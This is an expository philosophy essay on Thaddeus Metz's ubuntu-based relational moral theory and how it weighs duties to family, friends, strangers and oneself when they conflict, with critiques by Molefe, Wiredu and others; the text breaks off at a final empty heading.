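# How an ubuntu moral principle ranks duties when relationships conflict

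## The ubuntu principle and the problem of conflicting relationships

Ubuntu is an ethical ideal from southern Africa. The word means roughly "humanness" in Nguni languages such as Zulu and Xhosa. People often sum up the ideal in the maxim "a person is a person through other persons", which means both that human beings depend on a community to be who they are and that they should become good human beings by supporting others. Desmond Tutu, who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, described a person with ubuntu as generous, hospitable, friendly, caring and compassionate. Ubuntu helped shape the commission's preference for reconciliation over punishment after apartheid, and judges of the Constitutional Court appealed to it when they rejected the death penalty in 1995. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz recounts this background in "Toward an African Moral Theory", a 2007 article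 that he later revised for Ukpokolo's collection *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017).

In *A Relational Moral Theory*, Metz (2022) turns the ubuntu ideal into a single principle meant to state what all right acts have in common. The principle gives great weight to people's relationships, which can create conflicting duties.

Suppose a woman can save either her mother or a young adult she has never met from death, but not both. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Metz's work, ubuntu implies that she should save her mother because the two have a long-standing communal tie. In the same summary, a utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome for everyone, would save the stranger because the stranger probably uses up fewer resources. A Kantian, who holds that all persons have equal dignity, would leave the choice to chance.

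The ubuntu verdict is easy to reach here because both people stand to lose their lives, the daughter can save either without harming the other, and only her mother has any tie to her. It is less obvious what she should do if the stranger stands to lose far more than her mother does, if she can help her mother only by injuring the stranger, or if both people are close to her in different ways.

### The principle in its 2022 form

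According to Metz's principle, an act is right insofar as it respects individuals for their capacity to share communal relationships, and wrong insofar as it fails to. Metz uses "communal relationship" to mean any relationship that combines identity with solidarity, and he also calls such relationships harmonious or friendly. In *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory*, Woodard finds that identity and solidarity each have four parts, which concern thought, feeling, action and motive.

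| | Identity | Solidarity |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | being disposed to think of oneself as part of a "we" | attending to the other person so as to understand them and their goals |
| Feeling | enjoying a sense of belonging with the others | sympathising with them |
| Action | coordinating one's activity with theirs | acting to improve their condition |
| Motive | doing so for their sake, or for the sake of the relationship | doing so out of compassion or altruism |

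"Condition" here includes a person's character as well as their comfort, so a father who makes his son apologise to a neighbour may be showing solidarity with the boy, even though the boy will not enjoy it.

The 2007 article gives examples of identity and solidarity each existing without the other. In a firm, workers and managers may all refer to the company as "we" and cooperate on its projects while the workers care little about the managers' good. In the second example, two people sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each keeps pressing a button that benefits the other. Each knows what his own button does, but neither knows where the benefits he receives come from. They care for each other but don't think of themselves as a "we". Metz thought that if one had to choose which of the two to promote, it should usually be solidarity. He thought a relationship with both was better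 still, and compared it to friendship, or to love in a broad sense.

The definitions became somewhat stricter between 2007 and 2022. In the earlier version, identity required people to see themselves as members of a group that also counted them as members, to share ends, and to coordinate in pursuing them. They did not have to do any of this for one another's sake. The later list requires that motive, so workers who care for neither the managers nor the relationship would now fall short on identity as well.

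### From promoting harmony to respecting people

A larger change concerns what agents should do about communal relationships. Metz reached the 2007 principle by elimination, testing six readings of ubuntu against twelve moral judgments. He took six of the judgments to be shared about equally by Africans and Westerners, such as that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money. He took the other six to be more common among Africans, such as that it is wrong to settle policy over people's dissent instead of seeking consensus. Five of the readings gave basic moral weight, respectively, to human dignity, well-being, well-being within the limits of rights, the agent's own self-realisation, and solidarity with groups whose survival is threatened. Metz judged the sixth the most promising. It grew out of Tutu's remark that social harmony is the greatest good, and on this reading an action is right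 "just insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord".

People can pursue the goal of harmony by ugly means. The philosopher Allen Wood objected that the principle would have people violate ubuntu whenever doing so increased social harmony at all. Metz, in *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory*, declared himself "absolutely convinced" by this criticism of the bare principle. He had already conceded in the article that it needed restrictions, and he now proposed two ways to add them. One would have agents promote harmony without using substantial discord as a means, except against people who have been discordant themselves. The other would have agents promote harmony without degrading anyone's dignity, which a person has because she is capable of harmonious relationships.

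The second proposal already contains the central idea of the 2022 theory. Metz now holds that the capacity for communal relationships, not the relationships themselves, is "superlatively good for its own sake", and that agents have their basic duties towards the individuals who possess it. He thinks agents should honour this capacity rather than promote it. For example, someone who wants to promote promise-keeping will break a promise if that gets two other people to keep theirs, whereas someone who honours promise-keeping will keep her own promise.

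Honouring the capacity to relate communally means not stunting or impeding it, but it also has a positive side. As Woodard explains, Metz thinks each of us has strong moral reason to identify with others, show them solidarity, and enable them to do the same with third parties. Strangers can therefore ask us for more than non-interference.

A being has the capacity for communal relationship by its nature, whatever its current state. *Relational Moral Philosophy Needs Relational Moral Psychology*, Calcott and Earp's review of the book, notes that a drunk or sleeping person keeps it. A being is capable of communal relationship as a subject if it can think of itself as part of a "we" and show solidarity with others. It is capable as an object if human beings could include it in a "we" and advance its goals or its good. Metz defines moral status as the property that makes agents owe a being moral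 treatment for its own sake. Anything capable in both ways has full moral status, an animal capable only as an object has partial status, and a shrub has none. Nearly all human beings therefore have full status, but Calcott and Earp point out that newborn babies have only partial status on this account, and that psychopaths and some people with severe mental disabilities may too.

In the rescue case, the mother and the stranger therefore have the same full moral status, since both are capable of communal relationship as subjects and as objects. Decades of shared life with her daughter do not raise the mother's status. If she should be saved first, the reason must be something other than moral status.

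### One reading of ubuntu among several

The 2022 principle is one philosopher's formalization of a broader ideal. Metz grants that there is "no single African ethic" and describes himself as an outsider to the cultures he draws on, an American who moved to South Africa in 1999 and still does not know an indigenous African language well. He set out to construct a theory from African materials, not to record what any African people believes. Ancestors, the wise members of a clan who live on after bodily death and guide it, matter a great deal to many adherents, but they have no essential role in the principle because he wanted a theory that philosophers who do not believe in them could accept.

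Other accounts from the African tradition would set up the rescue differently. *Community in African Moral-Political Philosophy* (Metz, 2024) surveys several views about the source of moral status or dignity. One view bases it on clan membership, and Metz observes that an outsider would then have no moral status relative to the agent. A stranger from another clan would therefore have no claim of her own on the daughter. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye wrote of all human beings as one universal family, which includes the stranger. Polycarp Ikuenobe ties dignity to the moral use people actually make of their capacity for communal life, so presumably two people with the same capacity could differ in dignity.

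Below, "ubuntu" means Metz's 2022 principle, except where a sentence names another author.

### Duties to everyone and duties to one's own

On Metz's theory, the mother comes first because of her history with her daughter. His explanation relies on two kinds of duty. An agent owes an impartial duty to anyone with the relevant moral status, whatever the tie between them. For example, a walker who comes upon a drowning man ought to pull him out, whoever he is. A partial duty is stronger, or exists only, because of the agent's own tie to the person. A father should attend his daughter's school play, for example, but he need not attend every child's play in town.

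Metz (2025), in *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, accepts both impartial and partial duties. He grounds the impartial ones in the capacity to relate communally. He adds that an agent who has actually communed with people has "some extra moral reason" to meet their needs before other people's. So the daughter has a reason to rescue each of the two people in danger, and a further reason to rescue her mother. The weight of that further reason depends on closeness, by which Metz means how long and how strong the tie has been.

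He has used this part of the theory to argue against utilitarianism. In a chapter for Okyere-Manu's collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), he gives four objections to programming artificial intelligence to maximize well-being impartially, one of which is that such a system would violate a principle of "family first".

The extra reason to help one's own is a pro tanto reason, meaning that it counts in favour of an act but other reasons can outweigh it. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a reason to go, but a neighbour's need for a lift to hospital outweighs it. The promise still counts, which is why one owes the friend an apology. Woodard distinguishes this idea from a rule of thumb. If an act is pro tanto wrong, there is something against it because of the kind of act it is, whereas a rule of thumb means only that acts like it are usually wrong. For partial duties,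 this means that one can have a reason to favour one's mother in every case, even if that reason does not settle every case.

A restriction is a ban on treating innocent people in certain ways, even when doing so would bring about more good. The daughter may not kill the stranger for his kidneys, even if one would save her mother and the other a second patient. Metz holds that one normally may not treat innocent parties in a very unfriendly way, even to produce more friendliness overall. These qualifications allow for force against an aggressor.

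Given all these duties and reasons, it is an open question whether the principle yields a determinate ranking. Such a ranking compares every pair of options, contains no cycles, and is the same for everyone who correctly applies the principle to the same facts. If a woman's mother comes before her cousin, and her cousin before a stranger, then her mother must come before the stranger, and two careful judges of the case must agree that she does. The ranking may still vary with the agent. If the stranger's father is also at the scene, he ought to save the stranger. He and the woman do not disagree, because the facts of the case include that the stranger is his child and not hers.

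Metz complains that the Golden Rule is indeterminate in the many situations where someone has to bear a burden or where a good cannot go to everyone, and he expects a proper theory to be "much more informative and action-guiding". But in his 2007 article, one question he left for later work was whether an agent should promote a certain degree of harmony among insiders, such as family or clan, or a greater degree among outsiders. The move from promoting harmony to respecting people changes how one would put the question, but agents still have to choose whom to help. In 2025, discussing conflicts between the interests of particular animals and the stability of ecosystems, Metz wrote that one must calculate and balance, often on imperfect information, and that he had "no algorithm to suggest".

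## What makes one communal relationship closer than another

If the daughter had to choose between a friend and a cousin, instead of between her mother and a stranger, she would need to know which tie was closer. Metz measures closeness by length and strength, but he joins the two with "or" in one work and "and" in another. In his chapter for Okyere-Manu's collection, he writes that people owe more to those with whom they have related communally "for a long while or to a strong degree", such as family and colleagues. In his 2025 reply to critics, he says that a firm, like a parent, should consider its "long and strong ties" when deciding whom to aid.

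"Or" and "and" give different results, though the shift between them may be only a matter of style. An intense friendship of three months and a mild acquaintance of thirty years each earn some priority under "or", but neither does under "and". "Or" fits better with Metz's other examples, some of which involve very slight ties. Under either wording, it is unclear how many mild years would equal one intense year.

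Metz reports, citing a 1998 encyclopedia entry by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, that blood relations traditionally determined who had priority for aid. Metz thinks blood is a controversial basis for duties to help, and he uses communal ties instead. The two criteria usually give the same ranking, since most people grow up among their kin. But if a woman has an adopted sister and a cousin overseas whom she has never met, ranking by communal ties puts the sister first because the two have shared a life, even though the cousin is the blood relative.

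One practical advantage of ranking relationships by blood is that everyone who reads a family tree correctly will agree that a brother is nearer kin than a cousin. But this method can't rank a person's friends, colleagues and neighbours, who are all equally unrelated to her. Metz's criterion covers all of these people, though it requires harder judgments about what they have done together and how they feel about one another.

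### The tie between researchers and participants

Metz (2017), in *Ancillary care obligations in light of an African bioethic*, says more about what makes a relationship closer. He later reworked the paper into *A Relational Moral Theory*, according to the book's preface. Ancillary care is help that medical researchers give participants for conditions the study did not cause. Suppose a scientist studying malaria finds that a participant has long had schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, and she could treat him at little cost. She did not make him ill and never promised to treat him. Many people think she ought to help anyway, and Metz looks for the principle that best explains why.

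Metz disagrees with Henry Richardson, who wrote the first book on the subject. According to Richardson, participants who waive their privacy entrust part of their health to the researcher, so she must look after needs that she discovers by using their permission. Richardson bases this duty on the participants' autonomy. Metz replies that someone who freely pays an online seller also gives up some of his options, but the seller does not owe him help as a result. Metz also points out that Richardson appeals to how close the parties are and how long their relationship has lasted when he explains how much a researcher owes. Metz thinks these considerations belong in a theory about relationships, not autonomy.

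On Metz's account, the duty arises because the researcher and the participant have begun to think of themselves as a "we" engaged in a joint project. They already have part of a communal relationship, and respecting that relationship requires the rest, caring for each other's quality of life. Because "the closer the relationship between two parties, the greater the obligation to aid", a researcher owes more to people she has followed over time in a longitudinal study than to people who gave blood once.

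Richardson objected that a relational account would leave some people out. If researchers ask a man a few demographic questions and swab his cheek for DNA, and the sample reveals a fatal condition, surely they should warn him, although they hardly have a relationship with him. Metz answers that even if they have a duty to warn him, they probably have no duty to treat him at real cost, because the contact was brief and not very intense. He adds that people can owe each other something without having a full relationship. Metz sees the crossing guard at his son's school most days, and they exchange a nod and a smile. If the guard asked parents for small contributions towards his own son's school fees, Metz thinks he would have more of an obligation to give than if the guard were a stranger. A tie therefore doesn't have to reach a minimum closeness before it counts.

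The paper also describes weaker and stronger forms of identity and solidarity. People who identify with each other may feel pride or shame at what other members of their group do. When they identify more intensely, they appreciate one another's nature and value. Their cooperation can range from being open about the terms on which they deal with each other to choosing something because "this is who we are". In solidarity, someone may simply do what is likely to benefit another person, or may do it in order to benefit them and make them a better person.

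The duty to help depends on more than closeness, because Metz thinks that what people have shared determines the kind of help they owe. A doctor may have to cover a colleague's shift but need not clean his garage. Suppose a researcher has swapped stories with her local bartender for years. Metz thinks she should mind the bar for twenty minutes if the bartender has an urgent call, but she would not owe him medical care. She could therefore be closer to the bartender than to any of her research participants, even though the participants have a stronger claim to her medical help.

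Nurses and fieldworkers are often the ones who get to know the research participants. Metz says that their ties also count as ties of the principal investigator and her sponsors, since the staff act on their behalf. This is harder to fit with his other claims, because a sponsor in another country may never have thought of the participants as part of a "we" or felt anything for them. If the sponsor still counts as close to them, then an agent's closeness to someone does not always depend on the agent's own attitudes.

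### Status, role, affection and prospects

Closeness is different from moral status. Metz gives babies partial status, and Woodard notes that on Metz's theory only large differences in capacity affect a being's status. Two healthy newborns therefore have the same status, although each presumably has a special claim on its own parents.

Length and strength do not easily explain this claim. An hour after his daughter's birth, a father has almost no history with her, and she cannot yet think of herself as part of a "we" or sympathise with him. According to Calcott and Earp, Metz grants that pregnant women in particular can feel a sense of togetherness even with an early fetus, so the mother may already have months of history with the child. That does not explain the duty of a father who was away during the pregnancy, or of a couple who adopt the baby that morning. If they owe her a great deal,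 as nearly everyone believes, either their own devotion can make the relationship close without any history or reciprocation, or their duty has another source, such as having taken responsibility for her.

Formal roles are easier to separate from closeness. Metz thinks a medical professional can have a duty to cover for a colleague he works with, but not for a stranger who does the same job at another hospital. Similarly, an elderly woman might have a brother who has barely spoken to her for twenty years and an unrelated carer who has looked after her for two years, often staying late without pay when she is ill. The brother has the family role, but on Metz's criterion the carer may well be closer.

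Estrangement also raises the question of how to measure a relationship's length. Ruth and her brother have been siblings all their lives, but they related communally mainly as children. Metz's phrase "having related communally" suggests that only the years in which they did so count, and that those years may still count after the communal relationship ends. But in the 2017 paper, he gives the greater claim to those "already in communal relationship" with the agent. On that wording, the shared childhood may no longer matter, and Ruth's brother may now be little closer to her than a stranger is.

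On Metz's definition, affection alone does not make a relationship close either. Suppose a man adores a singer he has never met, worries when she is ill, and would gladly give her money. The psychologist Margaret Clark, whose work Calcott and Earp compare with Metz's, measures the strength of a communal tie by a person's motivation to respond to the other's need. By that measure, his tie to the singer is strong. For Metz it is weak at best, because they share no activity and she has never heard of him. Other philosophers give affection a larger role. Lange's survey of the debate, *The Ethics of Partiality*, includes affection and love, along with personal history and group membership, among the relationships that can give rise to special duties.

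One-sided ties also show that the criterion is incomplete. Metz defines identity and solidarity as ways in which one person relates to another, so the fan might show some of both towards the singer while she shows none towards him. Yet Metz speaks of closeness as holding between two parties, and three possible rules for measuring it each give a wrong result in some case. If closeness were the average of the two directions, the singer would owe something to every devoted stranger. If it were the weaker of the two, a newborn would be close to nobody. If only the agent's own attitudes counted, the singer would owe her fan nothing and a loving parent would owe a baby a great deal, but a cold father could reduce his duties by not caring.

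The possibility of a future relationship does not yet make two people closer. Metz (2010), in *For the Sake of the Friendship*, discusses a young girl drowning in a shallow pond, whom a passer-by ought to save although the two have never shared anything. Metz explains the duty by her capacity to share a way of life with others, not by the chance that a relationship would begin. The passer-by should save her even if she would stick out her tongue and run away, or would recover in a foreign hospital weeks after he had gone home. By the same reasoning, if Ruth's brother wrote that he wanted to make up, he would not yet be any closer to her. The prospect of making up might still be a good reason to answer his letter, since under the principle people should also form communal ties.

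### Scoring three relationships

A simple model, which is not Metz's own, illustrates how far length and strength can determine which of two relationships is closer. Each relationship gets a score from 0 to 10 for length, identity and solidarity, and the last two together make up its strength. One relationship is closer than another if it scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one.

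Suppose Ruth's friend from choir scores 5 for length, 8 for identity and 4 for solidarity, while her neighbour scores 4, 3 and 2. The friend scores higher on all three measures, so Ruth can tell that the friend is closer without deciding how much each measure matters.

She can't compare the friend with her brother or her carer so easily. Suppose her brother scores high on length, assuming their childhood still counts, and her carer scores high on solidarity. Each of the three now leads on one measure, so she can't rank them without weighting the measures. She multiplies each score by its measure's weight and adds the results. If length has a weight of 5, identity 1 and solidarity 2, the brother's total is 5 × 9 + 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 53.

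| | Length | Identity | Solidarity | Total with weights 5, 1, 2 | Total with weights 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brother | 9 | 4 | 2 | 53 | 27 |
| Friend | 5 | 8 | 4 | 41 | 41 |
| Carer | 2 | 5 | 9 | 33 | 57 |

The brother is closest and the carer last when length has the most weight, and the order reverses when solidarity does. Both sets of weights are consistent with Metz's 2007 view that solidarity usually matters more than identity, so that view doesn't determine the order. The order depends mostly on how much weight length has relative to solidarity. Equal weights would put the friend first with a score of 17, ahead of the carer with 16 and the brother with 15, but they are no more neutral than any other weights.

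One could multiply the sum of identity and solidarity by length instead of adding all three scores, on the grounds that many years without any communal relating do not make a communal tie. The friend would then score 60, the brother 54 and the carer 28. But multiplying would give a newborn almost no closeness to anyone, even devoted parents, because her score for length would be near zero.

The second year of a friendship may add more to it than the thirty-first, and scoring years to reflect this would change the totals. It would not change the comparison between the friend and the neighbour, which depends only on who is ahead on each measure. So some judgments of closeness hold on any reasonable scale and weights, while others require a defence of particular weights. Those other cases may prevent the principle from giving a determinate ranking, depending partly on whether the facts of a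 case could supply the weights.

### Distances from the self

Lange and Brandt, in *Partiality, Asymmetries, and Morality's Harmonious Propensity*, picture a person's relationships as distances in a kind of moral space, with intimates near, loosely associated colleagues further away, and strangers further still. Strangers are the baseline for how one may treat people where no special relationship exists. If the space has a single dimension, each relationship has one distance, and one can rank relationships by distance. But assigning that distance requires first combining the relationship's duration, identity and solidarity. Lange and Brandt leave open whether the space has several dimensions, which would allow for relationships that mix friendship with enmity.

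Like Metz, they think that closeness comes from a history of dealings with a person, and they explain more fully why one good encounter isn't enough. In one of their cases, Karen helps Leyla, a fellow commuter she has never met, to find her glasses. Leyla owes her gratitude, but she can fulfil that duty completely, whereas nobody ever finishes fulfilling the duties of friendship. They also cite the philosopher Niko Kolodny's comparison between a traveller who gets help from many strangers and one who gets help from a single companion. Only the second traveller ends up in a special relationship, even if both got the same amount of help. Kind acts therefore add to the length of a tie only if they belong to one history with the same person.

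Lange and Brandt also give weight to reciprocity. In their example, Chloe has volunteered as Daisy's drum teacher for ten years, while Emma and Fran have spent ten years playing in an ensemble together and helping each other with musical difficulties. Lange and Brandt judge that Emma and Fran have clearly stronger duties to each other than Chloe has to Daisy. They illustrate the difference with made-up units of happiness. A person might be allowed to give 1 unit to someone close to her instead of 5 to a stranger if the relationship is reciprocal, but if it is one-sided, she might be allowed to favor the person close to her only when the stranger would gain no more than 4.

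This would count against Ruth's carer, who gives far more than she receives. But it seems wrong to call a tie less close merely because one person is too ill to do much for the other. Calcott and Earp mention a parent who forgets to pack a sandwich for a small child. One might blame the parent, but nobody would blame the child for not packing one in return. So we should measure what each person gives against what they are able to give. Lange and Brandt avoid the hardest cases by setting aside the tie between parent and child and discussing people who can deal with each other on equal terms.

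Their space also places adversaries further away than strangers, and a single bad encounter can be enough to put someone there. If Ruth's brother had cheated her out of their parents' house, he might now be further from her than a stranger, despite their childhood together. The three scores cannot represent this because none of them can fall below zero. Adding a negative score for wrongs might give him the same total as an acquaintance, which would hide both the childhood and the fraud. Metz puts such wrongs in a separate category, which he calls discordant acts.

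## Why closeness should strengthen a duty

Knowing how close two people are does not explain why closeness should matter. The mother and the stranger in the rescue case have equal moral status, so why should the daughter's history with her mother count in the mother's favour? Um's *Solving the Puzzle of Partiality* calls this the puzzle of partiality. A solution has to accept that all people are equally valuable and still explain why our reasons to help those close to us are stronger than our reasons to help strangers.

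One can reconstruct Metz's solution as an argument with three premises:

1. People matter morally because of their capacity to relate communally.
2. Respecting this capacity in someone includes honouring what she has made of it with you.
3. An actual communal relationship with you is something she has made of it with you.

If all three premises are true, sharing a communal relationship with someone gives you a reason to help her that you don't have to help an equally needy stranger. The first premise is Metz's account of moral status, and the third more or less follows from his definition of a communal relationship, so the second is the one to test.

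Metz supports a similar idea by comparison with Kant, in a passage from his 2022 book that Woodard quotes. Kantians hold that people have dignity because they can set ends for themselves, and that one way to respect people is to help them achieve the particular ends they have set. If a woman has decided to collect coins, respecting her includes not getting in her way and perhaps giving her a few coins. By the same reasoning, respecting someone's capacity to relate communally would include supporting the relationships she has actually formed.

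This only partly supports Metz's conclusion, because anyone with a spare coin has the same reason to give it to the collector. Similarly, anyone would have a reason to support the mother's relationship with her daughter, and the daughter would have a reason to support the stranger's relationships with his own family. The words "with you" in the second premise need a separate defence.

Metz's distinction between honouring and promoting relationships gives one reason why closeness should strengthen a duty. Just as someone who honours promise-keeping keeps her own promises, someone who honours communal relationships would stand by the people she shares them with, instead of looking for the relationships anywhere in the world where she could do the most good. The comparison is limited, because people choose to make promises but don't choose their mothers. Metz wants to explain duties of aid that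 people haven't voluntarily taken on, so he can't say that a daughter agreed to put her mother first. He has to hold that sharing a life with someone creates a claim by itself.

Metz's evidence for this is largely intuitive. In his 2010 article, he asks us to compare repairing a broken friendship with starting a new one. He thinks most people would consider it better to repair the old one, even if both would bring the same pleasure. It would be a better test if the friends had lost touch because one moved away, since friends who have quarrelled may also owe each other apologies. Most people would probably still favor the old friend in that case, though perhaps less strongly.

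### The drowning daughter

The philosopher Motsamai Molefe doubts that a theory based on relationships can give the right reason for helping someone. In *Relational Ethics and Partiality*, Molefe (2017) imagines a father who finds two people drowning in a river, one of them his daughter, and can save only one. If relationships are what ultimately matter, he should save her because of the parent–child relationship. Molefe thinks the father should instead focus on the girl herself and the danger she is in, with the relationship at most in the background. Philosophers writing on partiality call this the focus problem.

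Metz rejected theories that make self-perfection the goal of morality, because they imply that the basic reason to help others is that it makes the helper a better person. He thought a good explanation should mention that the help is good for the people who receive it. Molefe applies this standard to Metz's own view and argues that explaining the duty to help by appeal to a relationship also fails it.

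One might reply that solidarity already involves caring about people for their own sake. Molefe answers that Metz's principle combined solidarity with identity, so an act without identity would fall short. If a passing stranger rescues the daughter, he shows solidarity with her, but they do not think of themselves as a "we". Molefe concludes that on Metz's principle the stranger's rescue "does not yet count as a right action", although the father's would. But surely what matters is that someone rescues her.

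This criticism goes too far even against the older principle. In the passage Molefe relies on, Metz ranks goodwill with a shared identity above goodwill without one, but calling one act better than another does not make the other wrong. The 2022 principle deals with the problem more thoroughly, because it holds that we owe our basic duties to individuals because of a capacity they have. Anyone who rescues the girl therefore respects her and acts rightly, and the basic reason to rescue her is a fact about her. Molefe knew of this alternative but explicitly set it aside. Metz had sketched it by 2010, when he was still unsure how it related to the principle of prizing relationships.

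However, the objection returns when the father has to choose. Both people in the river have the capacity to relate communally, so that capacity can't be his reason for saving his daughter first. Metz still has to mention the father's relationship with her to explain why she comes first.

To explain the role of relationships, the philosopher Simon Keller borrows a distinction between facts that are reasons and facts that merely allow other facts to be reasons. If you promise someone a lift to the airport, the promise is your reason to drive her there. The fact that nobody forced you to promise only allows the promise to be a reason. Similarly, Keller thinks the father's reason is that a rescue would be good for his daughter, and the relationship only allows this to be a reason for special treatment.

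Um is not convinced. Suppose a woman fixes her friend's car, and someone asks why she helped her friend and not an equally valuable person whose car had also broken down. She has to answer, "Because she is my friend." The friendship therefore seems to be part of her reason for favouring this person.

Um seems right about this, but the point weakens Metz's theory less than Molefe supposed. Um adds that thinking "she is my friend" means thinking of a particular person as special in light of the friendship. Likewise, a father who thinks "that's my daughter" is thinking about her. He also doesn't have to go through Metz's theory before he jumps in, because Metz asks what reasons people have to help, not what they should have in mind when they do.

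### Acting for the sake of a relationship

Metz thinks it is sometimes proper to act for the sake of a relationship itself. In the 2010 article he calls these "reasons of relationship". You might help a friend who has recently wronged you, for example, and say you are doing it for the friendship and not for him. Spouses often say they want a good marriage, which is not the same as wanting what is good for the other person.

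The daughter's extra reason to save her mother is different, because she has it only as one of the two people in the relationship. A reason of relationship can apply to anyone able to help or harm the relationship, which is why Metz says an impartialist can accept it. He imagines a theory on which everyone should promote friendly relationships and reduce unfriendly ones as much as possible, whether or not they are involved. In two of his examples, states act on reasons of relationship by giving school uniforms to children who can't afford them, to prevent alienation, and by choosing punishments likely to reconcile offenders with the people they have wronged.

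In this impartial form, reasons of relationship do not favour one's own relationships. They give a passer-by a reason to save the mother for the sake of her tie to her daughter, but they also give the daughter a reason to save the stranger for the sake of his ties to his wife and children. If he has more close relationships than her mother does, these reasons may on balance favour saving him. So one can accept them and still reject partial duties. To defend partial duties, Metz needs the further idea that people should honour the relationships they are in.

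Metz also considers a version of the focus problem, the worry that someone who values friendships treats friends as mere tools for having them. He replies that one can value both the friendship and the friend, and can refuse to preserve the friendship by degrading means. He thinks the worry applies mainly to theories on which we should promote relationships as much as possible, not to those on which we should honour them. His deepest reply is that a friend is irreplaceable, because you can't properly value the history you share with a particular person without valuing that person.

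The basic duties in Metz's 2022 theory are to individuals, not to relationships, so it is unclear what place reasons of relationship have in it. Either a reason to act for the sake of a friendship comes from respect for the friends, or the theory has a second basic value when it was meant to have only one.

### Room for oneself

People give special weight to their own lives as well as to their friends and relatives, and Molefe argues that Metz's theory doesn't allow for this. Suppose a man whose life project is to become a philosopher has enough money to fund his doctorate, but a friend needs money for a first degree. If he gives the money to his friend, he acts with both identity and solidarity. If he spends it on himself, he seems to act with neither, so the theory apparently requires him to give it away. He can't reply that he would be joining a community of philosophers, because Metz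 gives existing relationships priority over those that haven't begun.

In Molefe's other example, a man knows he would lead a more fulfilling life as a bachelor than as a husband. Molefe thinks Metz's theory would have him marry anyway, because married life involves identity and solidarity and single life does not. Someone who wanted to make art and never share it would face the same difficulty. Molefe adds that even if Metz found a way to let people favour themselves, it would be for the wrong reason, because it would depend on the contribution to their relationships.

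A reply can draw on *Duties to Oneself in the Light of African Values* (Metz 2025). Metz suggests that people should be friendly towards themselves, or respect themselves as beings capable of harmony with others and themselves. Identifying with oneself includes acting so that one can rely on oneself and carry out one's plans, which someone who deceives himself or runs up large debts fails to do. Solidarity with oneself means meeting one's own needs out of self-compassion, and people who hate themselves or stay in abusive relationships fall short of it.

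Metz tests the idea against a list of twenty duties that he expects people who believe in duties to oneself to accept, such as challenging exploitative treatment and not being a workaholic. He thinks basing these duties on self-respect better explains why people should not put up with humiliation by others. In his view, it also allows people to feel bad when they have done wrong, which a blanket requirement to be kind to oneself might not.

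Metz gives the example of a graduate student who feels guilty for neglecting her thesis, mostly because she has let herself down. Her case is a useful comparison for Molefe's would-be philosopher. He can relate communally just as his friend can, so if his friend deserves respect for this capacity, he does too. He therefore has a reason to pursue his studies for his own sake, not only because they would benefit his relationships with others.

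But Metz does not show that the bachelor may keep the money. He assumes that duties to oneself exist and asks what they have in common, not how much they weigh against other duties. He also distinguishes them from permissions not to do what is best for others. The bachelor seems to need such a permission, since he wants to know that he may stay single, not that he owes it to himself. Metz thinks that if there are duties to oneself, there are probably such permissions too, but he does not say how far they extend.

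Closeness makes the weighing harder. If people can relate communally to themselves, then each person's longest relationship is with herself, and for many people it may also be the strongest. Measuring closeness this way would give most people a stronger duty to themselves than to their mothers, which is not what "family first" means. Metz could say that closeness strengthens only duties to others, but he would have to explain why a relationship with oneself differs from other relationships in this respect.

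### Wiredu, Gyekye and Molefe on favouring one's own

Some African philosophers give partiality a smaller place in morality than Metz does. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu defends a principle of "sympathetic impartiality", which is close to the Golden Rule. Before acting, people should imagine themselves in the position of those the act affects and show due concern for their interests. Wiredu illustrates the need for this principle with an Akan symbol, a crocodile with two heads and one stomach. The heads stand for people's conflicting interests and the stomach for the interests they share.

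Molefe (2017), in *An African perspective on the partiality and impartiality debate*, argues that such a principle leaves room for favouring one's own child, although it seems not to. He relies on Wiredu's distinction between "ethics" and "an ethic". Ethics is morality in the strict sense, and consists of rules that every society needs, such as honesty. An ethic is a particular society's way of regulating matters such as marriage, child-rearing and burial. Molefe grants that Wiredu does not explicitly connect an ethic with partiality, but thinks the connection is implicit. If a parent can save only one of two drowning children, strict morality counts the children equally and gives no reason to choose either. The fact that one of them is the parent's own then gives a supplementary reason to save that child.

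Metz would reach the same verdict, but he considers the extra reason fully moral. On Molefe's reading of Wiredu, it is not strictly moral, and strict morality can override it. For instance, Wiredu condemns an Akan custom of killing a king's servants so that they could serve him in the afterlife. The king would probably not accept this if he were in a servant's place, so the custom fails the test of sympathetic impartiality, however special the tie between them. On this reading, a parent who saved the other child would presumably do nothing strictly wrong, which many parents would find hard to believe.

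Molefe (2016) had earlier argued, in *African Ethics and Partiality*, that impartiality is a poor fit for African ethics altogether. He cites the importance of the family and the practice of venerating one's own family's ancestors. He also quotes Wiredu's description of a good person, who provides for himself, his family and his wider kin as well as contributing to society, because "charity further afield must start at home".

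Gyekye's moderate communitarianism is harder to classify. He holds that people have duties to the common good, but also individual rights and some freedom to pursue their own goals. This would help the man who wants to fund his doctorate. But Gyekye's view gives relatives no obvious priority, because he defines the common good as the goods all human beings need to function, and a stranger needs these as much as a cousin does. Molefe finds that Gyekye sometimes seems to allow for partiality and elsewhere embraces impartiality without arguing for it. According to Metz, Gyekye also thinks there is in principle no limit to what a person might have to do for others. If so, people could have very little room for their own projects and family when others' needs are great.

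Molefe's preferred account starts from personhood. In much African thought, "person" is a term of moral praise. People are born human but become persons by developing virtues, which they can fail to do. In *Personhood and partialism in African philosophy*, Molefe (2018) argues that this ideal supports favouring both oneself and those close to one. Becoming a person is each individual's central project, so she should give it priority. She can complete it only by relating well to others, starting with her family, then her kin and then society. Someone who travelled the world helping the poor while neglecting her own family would be far from a person in this sense. Outsiders still have claims, which Molefe describes using the South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose's phrase "permeable boundaries".

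Personhood explains the importance of one's own life more directly than Metz's theory does, but it makes the focus problem worse. If the father should save his daughter ultimately because this perfects him, his basic reason is about himself. Metz originally objected to theories of self-perfection on this ground. Molefe knows the objection and treats the agent's stake in being moral as an advantage, because it explains why she should care about morality at all. He also cites David Lutz's view that in a true community people can achieve their own good only by promoting the good of others. Even if Lutz is right, it does not follow that the daughter's good is the father's basic reason for saving her.

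### Toxic families and loyal gangs

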